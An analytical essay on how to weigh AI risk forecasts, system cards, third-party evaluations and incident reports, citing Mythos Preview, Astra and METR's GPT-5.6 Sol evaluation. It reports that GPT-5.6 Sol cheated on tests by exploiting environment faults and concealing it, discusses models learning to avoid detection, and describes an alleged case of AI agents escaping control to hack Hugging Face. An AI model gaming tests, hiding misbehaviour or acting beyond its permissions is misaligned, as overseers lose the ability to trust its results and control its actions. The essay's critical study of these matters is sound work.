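From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts in a relevant field, such as AI or biology, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

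Domain experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Language models also did better than expected on three tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. On average, the experts had given the four outcomes a 24.6% chance, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

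Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be expected to average only 50%. When such a forecaster predicts a quantity such as a test score, the probability they give to a result at least as high as the actual one is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the institute's figures are probabilities of this kind and the four results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. But the same advances in language models probably drove all four results. If the results were perfectly correlated, averages this low would occur about 10% and 25% of the time. The tournament is therefore fairly good evidence that the superforecasters underestimated AI, and weaker evidence that the experts did.

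The experts' AI forecasts may have been more accurate because experts expect a lot from technology in general, rather than because of any insight about AI. They also predicted more progress than the superforecasters on climate technology, where it made them less accurate. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

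Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat extending the trend. The institute points out that the rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The rules would do badly in a year when a trend broke.

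Correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose views about human extinction to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. Luck accounts for part of anyone's score on 38 questions, so a modest correlation could have gone unnoticed, but neither people who think the risk is high nor people who think it is low can claim that the best forecasters agree with them. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

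### Later forecasts by experts and crowds

The institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. So far, the panel's checkable forecasts have mostly been too low.

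In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader replied that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. The forecast for 2026 was still much too low, but two newly solved problems are weak evidence that progress came four years early.

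The panel may have underestimated progress again in spring 2026. Its median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and its median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The increase to that figure was 84% of the rise the experts expected by the end of the year. The same experts put AGI, under a demanding definition, at 2050 if it arrives this century. Their underestimate of one year's progress is a reason to ask whether that date allows for the faster pace, though the date could still be right.

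The evidence on biological risk is mixed. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert's forecast, which nobody can score yet, was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

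Forecasters could, however, predict the outcome of an experiment. The organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models from mid-2025 helped people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* found that superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, so the models had apparently helped less than they expected. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models can help people with limited training match or outperform experts on biology tasks done at a computer. Both findings can be true, since someone may answer questions about a procedure well and still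 be unable to carry it out.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a longer record. Metaculus analysed 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found that its users' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. A version that gives more weight to users with good records scored 0.182. On 88 questions about quantities or dates, the users' forecast scored 0.096, against 0.172 for someone who treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely. (This score averages the Brier scores for every possible cut-off, so lower is again better.)

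Metaculus published the analysis to rebut a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance. A commenter noted the conflict of interest and asked for the data. The site's simulation supports its main point, because even perfectly calibrated forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. But the site compared its users' forecasts with a constant forecast of 50%, which is easy to beat if most of the events didn't happen. Where 30% of events happen, a constant forecast of 30% scores 0.21. The analysis also doesn't report a signed error, and its questions range from chip exports to company strategy, so it can't show whether Metaculus users are biased towards alarm.

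### Did a worried group overstate the danger?

A survey by the website AI Digest comes closer to testing that. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast what AI would do by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction. If worry inflates forecasts, this group should have overestimated what AI would do by the end of 2025.

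The table combines the survey's median forecasts with results from the tournament, the expert panel and the laboratory trial.

| Subject | Question | Forecast | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Olympiad gold and three test scores (tournament) | Experts 24.6%, superforecasters 9.7% | All four happened | Too low |
| | Hard programming problems, 2026 (panel) | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
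| | RE-Bench: machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert (survey) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| | FrontierMath: very hard mathematics (survey) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| | SWE-bench Verified: software faults (survey) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| | OSWorld: simple computer tasks (survey) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| | Cybench: hacking competitions (survey) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| **Commercial use** | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
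| **Harm** | OpenAI raises its risk level in three areas (survey) | 60%, 65% and 30% | It raised all three | Too low |
| | Models help people in a laboratory (trial) | Not comparable | Apparently less than expected | Apparently too high |
| | AI causes an epidemic or human extinction | Varies widely | No result | Unknown |
| **Public reaction** | Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem (survey) | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

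The worried respondents did not generally exaggerate what AI would be able to do. They predicted scores that were too high on the software faults test, too low on the hacking and computer use tests, and very close on the other two. The overall FrontierMath figure makes them look slightly more accurate than they were, because it combines errors in both directions. The median forecast was well below the final score before OpenAI announced its o3 model and somewhat above it afterwards.

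Revenue surprised respondents most. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was too low because it used old data for OpenAI, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 87% of the ranges for software faults.

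OpenAI's risk levels are a poor measure of harm, because a company can raise a level as a precaution. The three levels that rose concerned cybersecurity, models' ability to act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The survey gave the weapons category only a 30% chance of going from "medium" to "high". If the three forecasts had been calibrated and independent, there would still have been about a 12% chance of all three rises, so luck could explain why the forecasts were too low. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

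Some respondents went wrong by trying to correct for companies' incentives. They expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, because the scores would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why the Cybench forecasts were too low, and that it may also have slightly affected the forecasts about weapons. Companies probably did have this incentive, but it had less effect than these respondents assumed.

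They also overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. The question was about other people's opinions, so this doesn't mean that they exaggerated the danger. People who spend their time thinking about AI may have expected everyone else to start doing the same.

Epoch AI doesn't report whether the more worried half of the group was less accurate, but it did compare people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better on the capability tests, though chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 39% of the time. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Each of them did worst on a question where they had predicted too much progress, which fits the project's finding, when it graded *AI 2027*, that progress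 had been slower than predicted. Those ranks cover only the staff who agreed to be named. Eli Lifland kept his own rank private because he had chosen the scoring method and decided how questions resolved.

The tournament results were similar. AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%, but domain experts forecast AI progress more accurately. The AI Digest respondents were volunteers forecasting a single year, and a group's median forecast may be more moderate than the views of members who speak in public. Still, these results count against the claim that people who fear AI routinely exaggerate its abilities.

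### From capability to catastrophe

It is tempting to conclude that people who were right about capabilities are probably right about catastrophe too. But a catastrophe forecast contains a second judgement, about what happens once the capability exists:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{capability})$$

Suppose two people both give a 90% chance that AI will be able to do all research work by 2035. One thinks this would lead to catastrophe 20% of the time, the other 0.2% of the time. Their overall estimates of catastrophe are then 18% and 0.18%, leaving out any catastrophe that could happen without the capability. If the capability arrives, both get the same excellent score for predicting it, and their estimates rise to 20% and 0.2%. The estimates still differ by a factor of 100, and the successful forecast is no evidence of which person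 is right.

A good record of forecasting AI capabilities answers one objection to a warning, that the person issuing it is too excited about the technology. People who thought catastrophe unlikely only because they believed powerful AI was far away should raise their estimates when progress is faster than they expected, but those who had other reasons need not. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, differ about when human-level AI will arrive largely because they disagree about how much benchmark scores mean.

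Waiting for events doesn't settle the second judgement quickly either. Suppose models have gained all the abilities specified in the biological-risk study. Using the study's figures, the chance of seeing no large epidemic in 20 years is 74% if the annual risk is now 1.5%, and 94% if it has stayed at 0.3%. Someone who first thought the two risk figures equally likely would be only 56% confident in the lower one after 20 years without a large epidemic.

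Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to conditional questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest in predicting a wide variety of events. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. People may not have the same weakness, but that shouldn't be assumed. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* similarly cautions about using short-term accuracy to judge long-term forecasts.

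### Should extinction probabilities guide policy?

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability alone doesn't provide one. A probability can come from past cases, as it does when insurers price car insurance, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. It can also come from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory for AI.

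That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, and few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates mostly measure how much different groups worry.

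They also argue that a track record can't identify whom to trust. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability and another is identical except for never going below 1%. If all true probabilities between 0% and 100% are equally common, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably show which is better. That figure is correct, but the comparison mixes the few overestimated risks with a huge number of ordinary questions. Scoring only the forecasts of 1% would take far fewer. If someone says 1% for dangers whose real chance is one in a million, about 300 independent questions without a single event would be enough to reject the 1% figure at the usual 5% level. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore detectable in principle, but no AI organisation has such a record, and good calibration on 300 lesser dangers would still be weak evidence about extinction.

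They also claim that the estimates are probably too high. They argue that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and that in AI safety circles giving a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. They add that some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who says 0% for an event that then happens, which pushes uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range. The points about selection and social pressure are reasonable, but they don't show how large the effect is. The point about scoring is weaker. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1.99% should say 1%, which isn't an exaggeration, even though it looks high beside 0.01%, because it is the average of their beliefs.

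If they had to trust either group, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts, because earlier research found that experts forecast worse. The tournament's results weaken the case for that preference, since the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the superforecasters were further from the truth on AI progress.

One reader of the essay objected that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would probably increase the risk of extinction, as they also claim. They set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, on the ground that those who want to limit freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is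 low, and it doesn't let a legislator avoid estimating the risk. Under the cost-loss rule, rejecting an effective safeguard that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent amounts to treating the risk as below 1%.

Another reader pointed out that AI risk has no natural baseline, which is a problem for both sides. An estimate of the risk from asteroids can assume that nobody tries to deflect them, but companies make AI systems more controllable in the ordinary course of building a product. A legislator therefore can't use a general "probability of doom" to work out how much a particular law would reduce the danger. Conditional forecasts still depend on judgement, but they at least address the right question. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for example, specified the abilities that would raise the risk of an epidemic.

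Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, not to stop publishing. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where past accuracy is a better guide than it is for extinction. To address extinction risk, they recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The first reader replied that governments should also make sure those policies would do more good than harm if the risk were high.

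## Warnings drawn from safety tests and system cards

Outsiders can check a warning about an existing model by testing the model, whereas nobody can usefully check an extinction forecast by waiting. Many warnings about existing models appear in a *system card*, a document in which a developer describes a new model, the tests that its staff and outside partners ran, the risks they found and the decision about release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, is more than 240 pages long.

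### From a test result to a warning

A safety team has to make several decisions before a test result becomes a public warning, and it has some discretion in each.

The team first chooses the tests. Anthropic used to give its models a set of automated research tasks, because a model that failed them was unlikely to speed up research much. Mythos Preview passed nearly all the thresholds, so the tasks could no longer show that it was unlikely to do so. Anthropic relied instead on trends in scores, which it called highly noisy, and on reports from staff, which it called inherently subjective.

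*Capability elicitation* means drawing out a model's best performance, for example by giving it tools, better prompts or more time, or by using a version without safeguards. In one test of making code run faster, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard software setup and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Anthropic equated a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up with forty, so the model fell below the eight-hour mark with the standard setup but passed the forty-hour mark with the experimental one. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic reported the highest score from any version of the model, which tends to make the model look more dangerous.

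The team then compares the results with a threshold, whose wording rarely settles every case. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses one threshold if it can "significantly help" certain groups make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic accepted that, read very literally, this describes many existing models, because they make people more productive in general. It applied a stricter standard, help comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and concluded that Mythos Preview fell short. That reading is sensible, since a threshold that nearly every model crosses is useless. But Anthropic set it out in the same document in which it cleared the model, and said it would probably revise the policy to match.

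The developer then chooses words to describe the risk. Anthropic described the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones as "low (with substantial uncertainty)", without giving a probability for either. Finally, company leaders decide whether to release the model, and they can be more cautious than their policy requires, as Anthropic was when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public.

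### What OpenAI's risk levels claim

OpenAI's 2026 announcements about hacking show how much the wording matters. Its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a High level and a Critical level above it. A model reaches High if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

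| OpenAI's claim | What it asserts | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex "treated as High" as a precaution (February) | OpenAI will apply the safeguards for High without being sure that the model has reached it | Evidence that OpenAI didn't apply them. A weak model would only make the precaution unnecessary |
| "Cannot rule out" Critical for Astra (7 August) | OpenAI's evidence at the time was compatible with Critical | Results that OpenAI already had and that put Astra clearly below Critical |
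| Astra reached Critical (1 September) | Astra has the ability | Repeated failures by Astra in independent tests on many hardened systems, with full access and good elicitation |

Only the September claim is directly about what a model can do. OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its August conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Eleven days later, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

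A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a capability level can hardly be wrong, but readers can check how often models described this way turned out to have reached it. If OpenAI used the phrase about ten models and later found that one had reached the level, readers could take the next use to mean a roughly 10% chance that the model has reached it.

The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is good but incomplete. Astra scored 100% on a test of attacking known flaws, some of which might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. These results support the claim that Astra is dangerous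 if misused, but outsiders can't use them to confirm the level of risk, because OpenAI didn't define "many" in its criteria and described successes against only a few kinds of software.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reassured readers that Astra's safeguards were strong enough for release. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore depends on other safeguards to stop the remaining 8.5%. The warning may bring OpenAI attention, while the reassurance allows it to sell the model, so readers should check the two claims separately. The warning also has a drawback for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company told customers the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

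### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

People who suspect that such warnings are marketing often cite GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of the language model, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may still have been justified, because OpenAI spent those months looking for misuse and would have had time to respond to any it found. But OpenAI had not said beforehand what result would count against its fears, so the episode is weak evidence for either side.

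Mythos Preview is a better case because Anthropic made claims that others could test. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* attributes the delay of GPT-2 to general precaution and the restriction of Mythos Preview to a specific ability to attack software. According to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*, Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair their software first.

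Anthropic also promised these partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than that, since it spends only what it takes to run the model. They also introduce large customers to the product. In The Straits Times, Parmy Olson pointed out that Anthropic was preparing its share sale at the time.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, felt that "we were played". In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he argued that the tests were much easier than real attacks, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than its predecessors.

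His objection about the tests is partly right. Anthropic's main test of attacking Firefox left out the browser's sandbox, which confines harmful code, and several other defences. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card. It also reported that in an outside test the model failed to find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The Firefox result is therefore evidence that the model can build one difficult part of an attack, but not that it can break into an ordinary user's computer.

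Marcus acknowledges that the freely available models worked on a simplified version of the task. If that means someone first pointed them to the faulty code, they did much less than a model that searches a whole program. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same program and count their false alarms.

The improvement was incremental by some measures but not others. On one test of reproducing known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* describes this as solid incremental progress, though the failure rate roughly halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%. The gap was much larger on Firefox, where Opus 4.6 exploited the browser's flaws only twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview did so very reliably. However, nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes depended on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed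 those, the model still did better than its predecessors, but the headline result had overstated the range of flaws it could exploit.

### What outside tests confirmed

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

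AISI's tests confirmed that the model was better at hacking than earlier ones and that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. As AISI stated, they didn't confirm that the model could defeat a well-defended organisation, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The published tests also didn't check Anthropic's count of thousands of unknown flaws, and no laboratory test could show what criminals would have done if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

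Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. Even if the new version were no better, a rise at least that large would occur by luck nearly one time in five. The new version also completed a second simulation, of industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that simulation before, so luck is a less convincing explanation for the improvement as a whole.

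The results also depend on the budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. Willison (2026) repeats the observation that results improved as AISI spent more money. So a failure within the limit is weak evidence that a well-funded attacker would fail.

News outlets ran opposite headlines about AISI's first report. The journalist Tom Quinn wrote that it was still unclear whether the model was a fundamental threat, while the trade publication Computing ran the headline *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Both articles described real findings, but either headline alone would have given readers a poor idea of the evidence.

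Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June, nine weeks after the restriction, Anthropic released a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking. The release didn't test Anthropic's April warning, which was about general release without adequate safeguards, so it doesn't prove that the danger was exaggerated. Serious misuse that got past the new safeguards would be evidence against the later reassurance. Three days after the release, Anthropic had to suspend access for more than two weeks to comply with American export controls, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces. A company that advertises a dangerous ability may invite such restrictions, though the notice doesn't establish that the April warning caused them.

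### Was Mythos near the trend?

In May, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* relied on a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam to argue that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic had reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. Using its own version of the index, it found that its models' scores had recently risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the earlier period from the later one.

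Both conclusions can be right because they compare the model with different things. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi explains that Naam found the model broke the trend for Anthropic but not for the industry, because Anthropic had moved from well behind OpenAI to slightly ahead. In an invented example, the best score from any company rises from 150 to 155 to 160, while Anthropic's best rises from 144 to 149 to 160. Anthropic's second gain is more than double its first, but the industry's pace hasn't changed. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, disputes that Naam's analysis means much. A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter noted that both conclusions use Anthropic's own data for the model, so neither is an independent check on the other.

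Marcus's point is a good answer to people who took Mythos Preview as a sign that superintelligence was near. It is a weaker answer to the warning about hacking, because a jump in one subject may not show up in a general index. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. A model can also become dangerous without exceeding the trend, if the trend itself reaches a dangerous level of ability.

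### One evaluation with three results

An evaluator can change a headline without changing any data. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

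| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lower figure would put the model behind Mythos Preview, while the higher is nearly seven working weeks. An issuer could truthfully report either number, depending on whether it wanted to reassure people or alarm them.

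Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, may understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes several of the long tasks that provide the most information. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. This is better practice than Marcus and a co-author found in an earlier case. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, they praised METR's technical report on time horizons but complained that METR's blog and tweets had dropped the report's careful qualifications.

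METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the reassuring conclusion relied partly on evidence from the model's own developer.

METR also took some comfort from the misbehaviour. OpenAI had noticed fairly open cheating and concealment and shared what it found, so METR thought the company would probably notice worse tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more that the model had learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is consistent, but it means a clean test result alone can't reassure METR. It would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell a well-behaved model from one that hides its behaviour.

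### Faster researchers and faster research

The Mythos Preview card was alarming about hacking but reassuring about automated research. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, but the company concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so more output per person doesn't bring an equal increase in progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the fourfold gain. If the pace grows as a fixed power of productivity, this estimate implies that a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

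The same distinction applies to the index Anthropic introduced in September, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads. If Claude took over a quarter of the work but did it no faster or better than people had, the index would rise to 25% but progress would not speed up. A high figure shows that Anthropic depends on Claude, but Anthropic would have to measure the results of the research to show that it had accelerated.

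The way Anthropic reached its reassuring conclusion deserves as much scrutiny as its warnings. It attributed the recent rise in its models' scores to human discoveries, mainly because the people involved said so in interviews, and it withheld the details, which it called "research-sensitive". In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace a junior researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of improvements to the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but it didn't talk to them. When staff claimed the model had made a major discovery, Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was smaller than it first seemed, or different. It admitted that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias.

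Anthropic said it was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. METR later estimated that Anthropic was working about twice as fast on well-specified tasks by October, but this doesn't refute the conclusion, because newer models had arrived by then.

### Who pays the testers and approves their reports

Outside evaluators reduce a developer's control over the evidence, but they have their own incentives. An evaluator that sells tests to developers risks losing a customer if it reports a serious danger, though it may gain business if people think such dangers are common. Evaluators that take no payment, such as METR, still need developers to give them access to future models.

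OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included the same notice.

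Funding can matter even if it doesn't change the test. Epoch AI published its FrontierMath test in November 2024 but didn't disclose that OpenAI had funded it until December, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. OpenAI could see most of the problems and answers, though it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have pushed harder for openness. The late disclosure kept readers, and mathematicians who had contributed problems, from judging the arrangement, though it isn't evidence that the score was false.

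Future jobs are another incentive. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should check developers' claims, lists where its contributors went after finishing the work. One writer joined Anthropic, an adviser joined OpenAI, and two writers joined the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. These moves don't show that the report is biased, and disclosing them lets readers take them into account.

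Two reforms might give evaluators more independence. The first is *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with the continuing access to its systems that METR thinks a reliable verdict requires. Dario Amodei's September proposal included them. The second is a right to publish, since access isn't enough if the company can redact the most informative evidence, as METR's October study of Anthropic showed.

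*Outside auditors* would check a company's conduct against the law or its own policy. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require an independent audit. It has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In November 2026 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that SB 53 gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims, but that California still needs to strengthen the organisations and methods for doing so. Where no law requires access, a company can choose its evaluators and set their terms.

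### A checklist for reading a system card

1. Is the main claim about what the model can do, what the developer can't rule out, or what precautions it will take?
2. Which version did the testers use, and with what tools, time and budget? A failure under tight limits is weak evidence of safety.
3. Has the model outgrown any of the tests, and did the developer replace them with measurements or with opinions?
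4. Has the developer changed a threshold, or its reading of one, since the previous card?
5. Which real-world defences did the test leave out?
6. Would another reasonable scoring rule or starting date change the conclusion?
7. Did the developer investigate surprising results in both directions, or only the ones it doubted?
8. Which outsiders tested the model, who paid them, and who could block or redact their findings?
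9. How long did staff use the model before the public learned of its risks? Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, six weeks before the system card appeared. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required by their RSP* argues that Anthropic's own policy called for an earlier account.
10. What result would make the developer withdraw the warning, and what result would make it withdraw the reassurance?

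## What incident reports include and leave out

Readers don't have to wait years to find out whether an incident report is true, as they do with many forecasts. But they see only the incidents that somebody noticed and chose to publish.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its AI agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI had publicly reported about a third of them. No court has tested the allegations, and IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI told NPR that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found (*California sues OpenAI over hacking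 risks*, KPBS, 2026).

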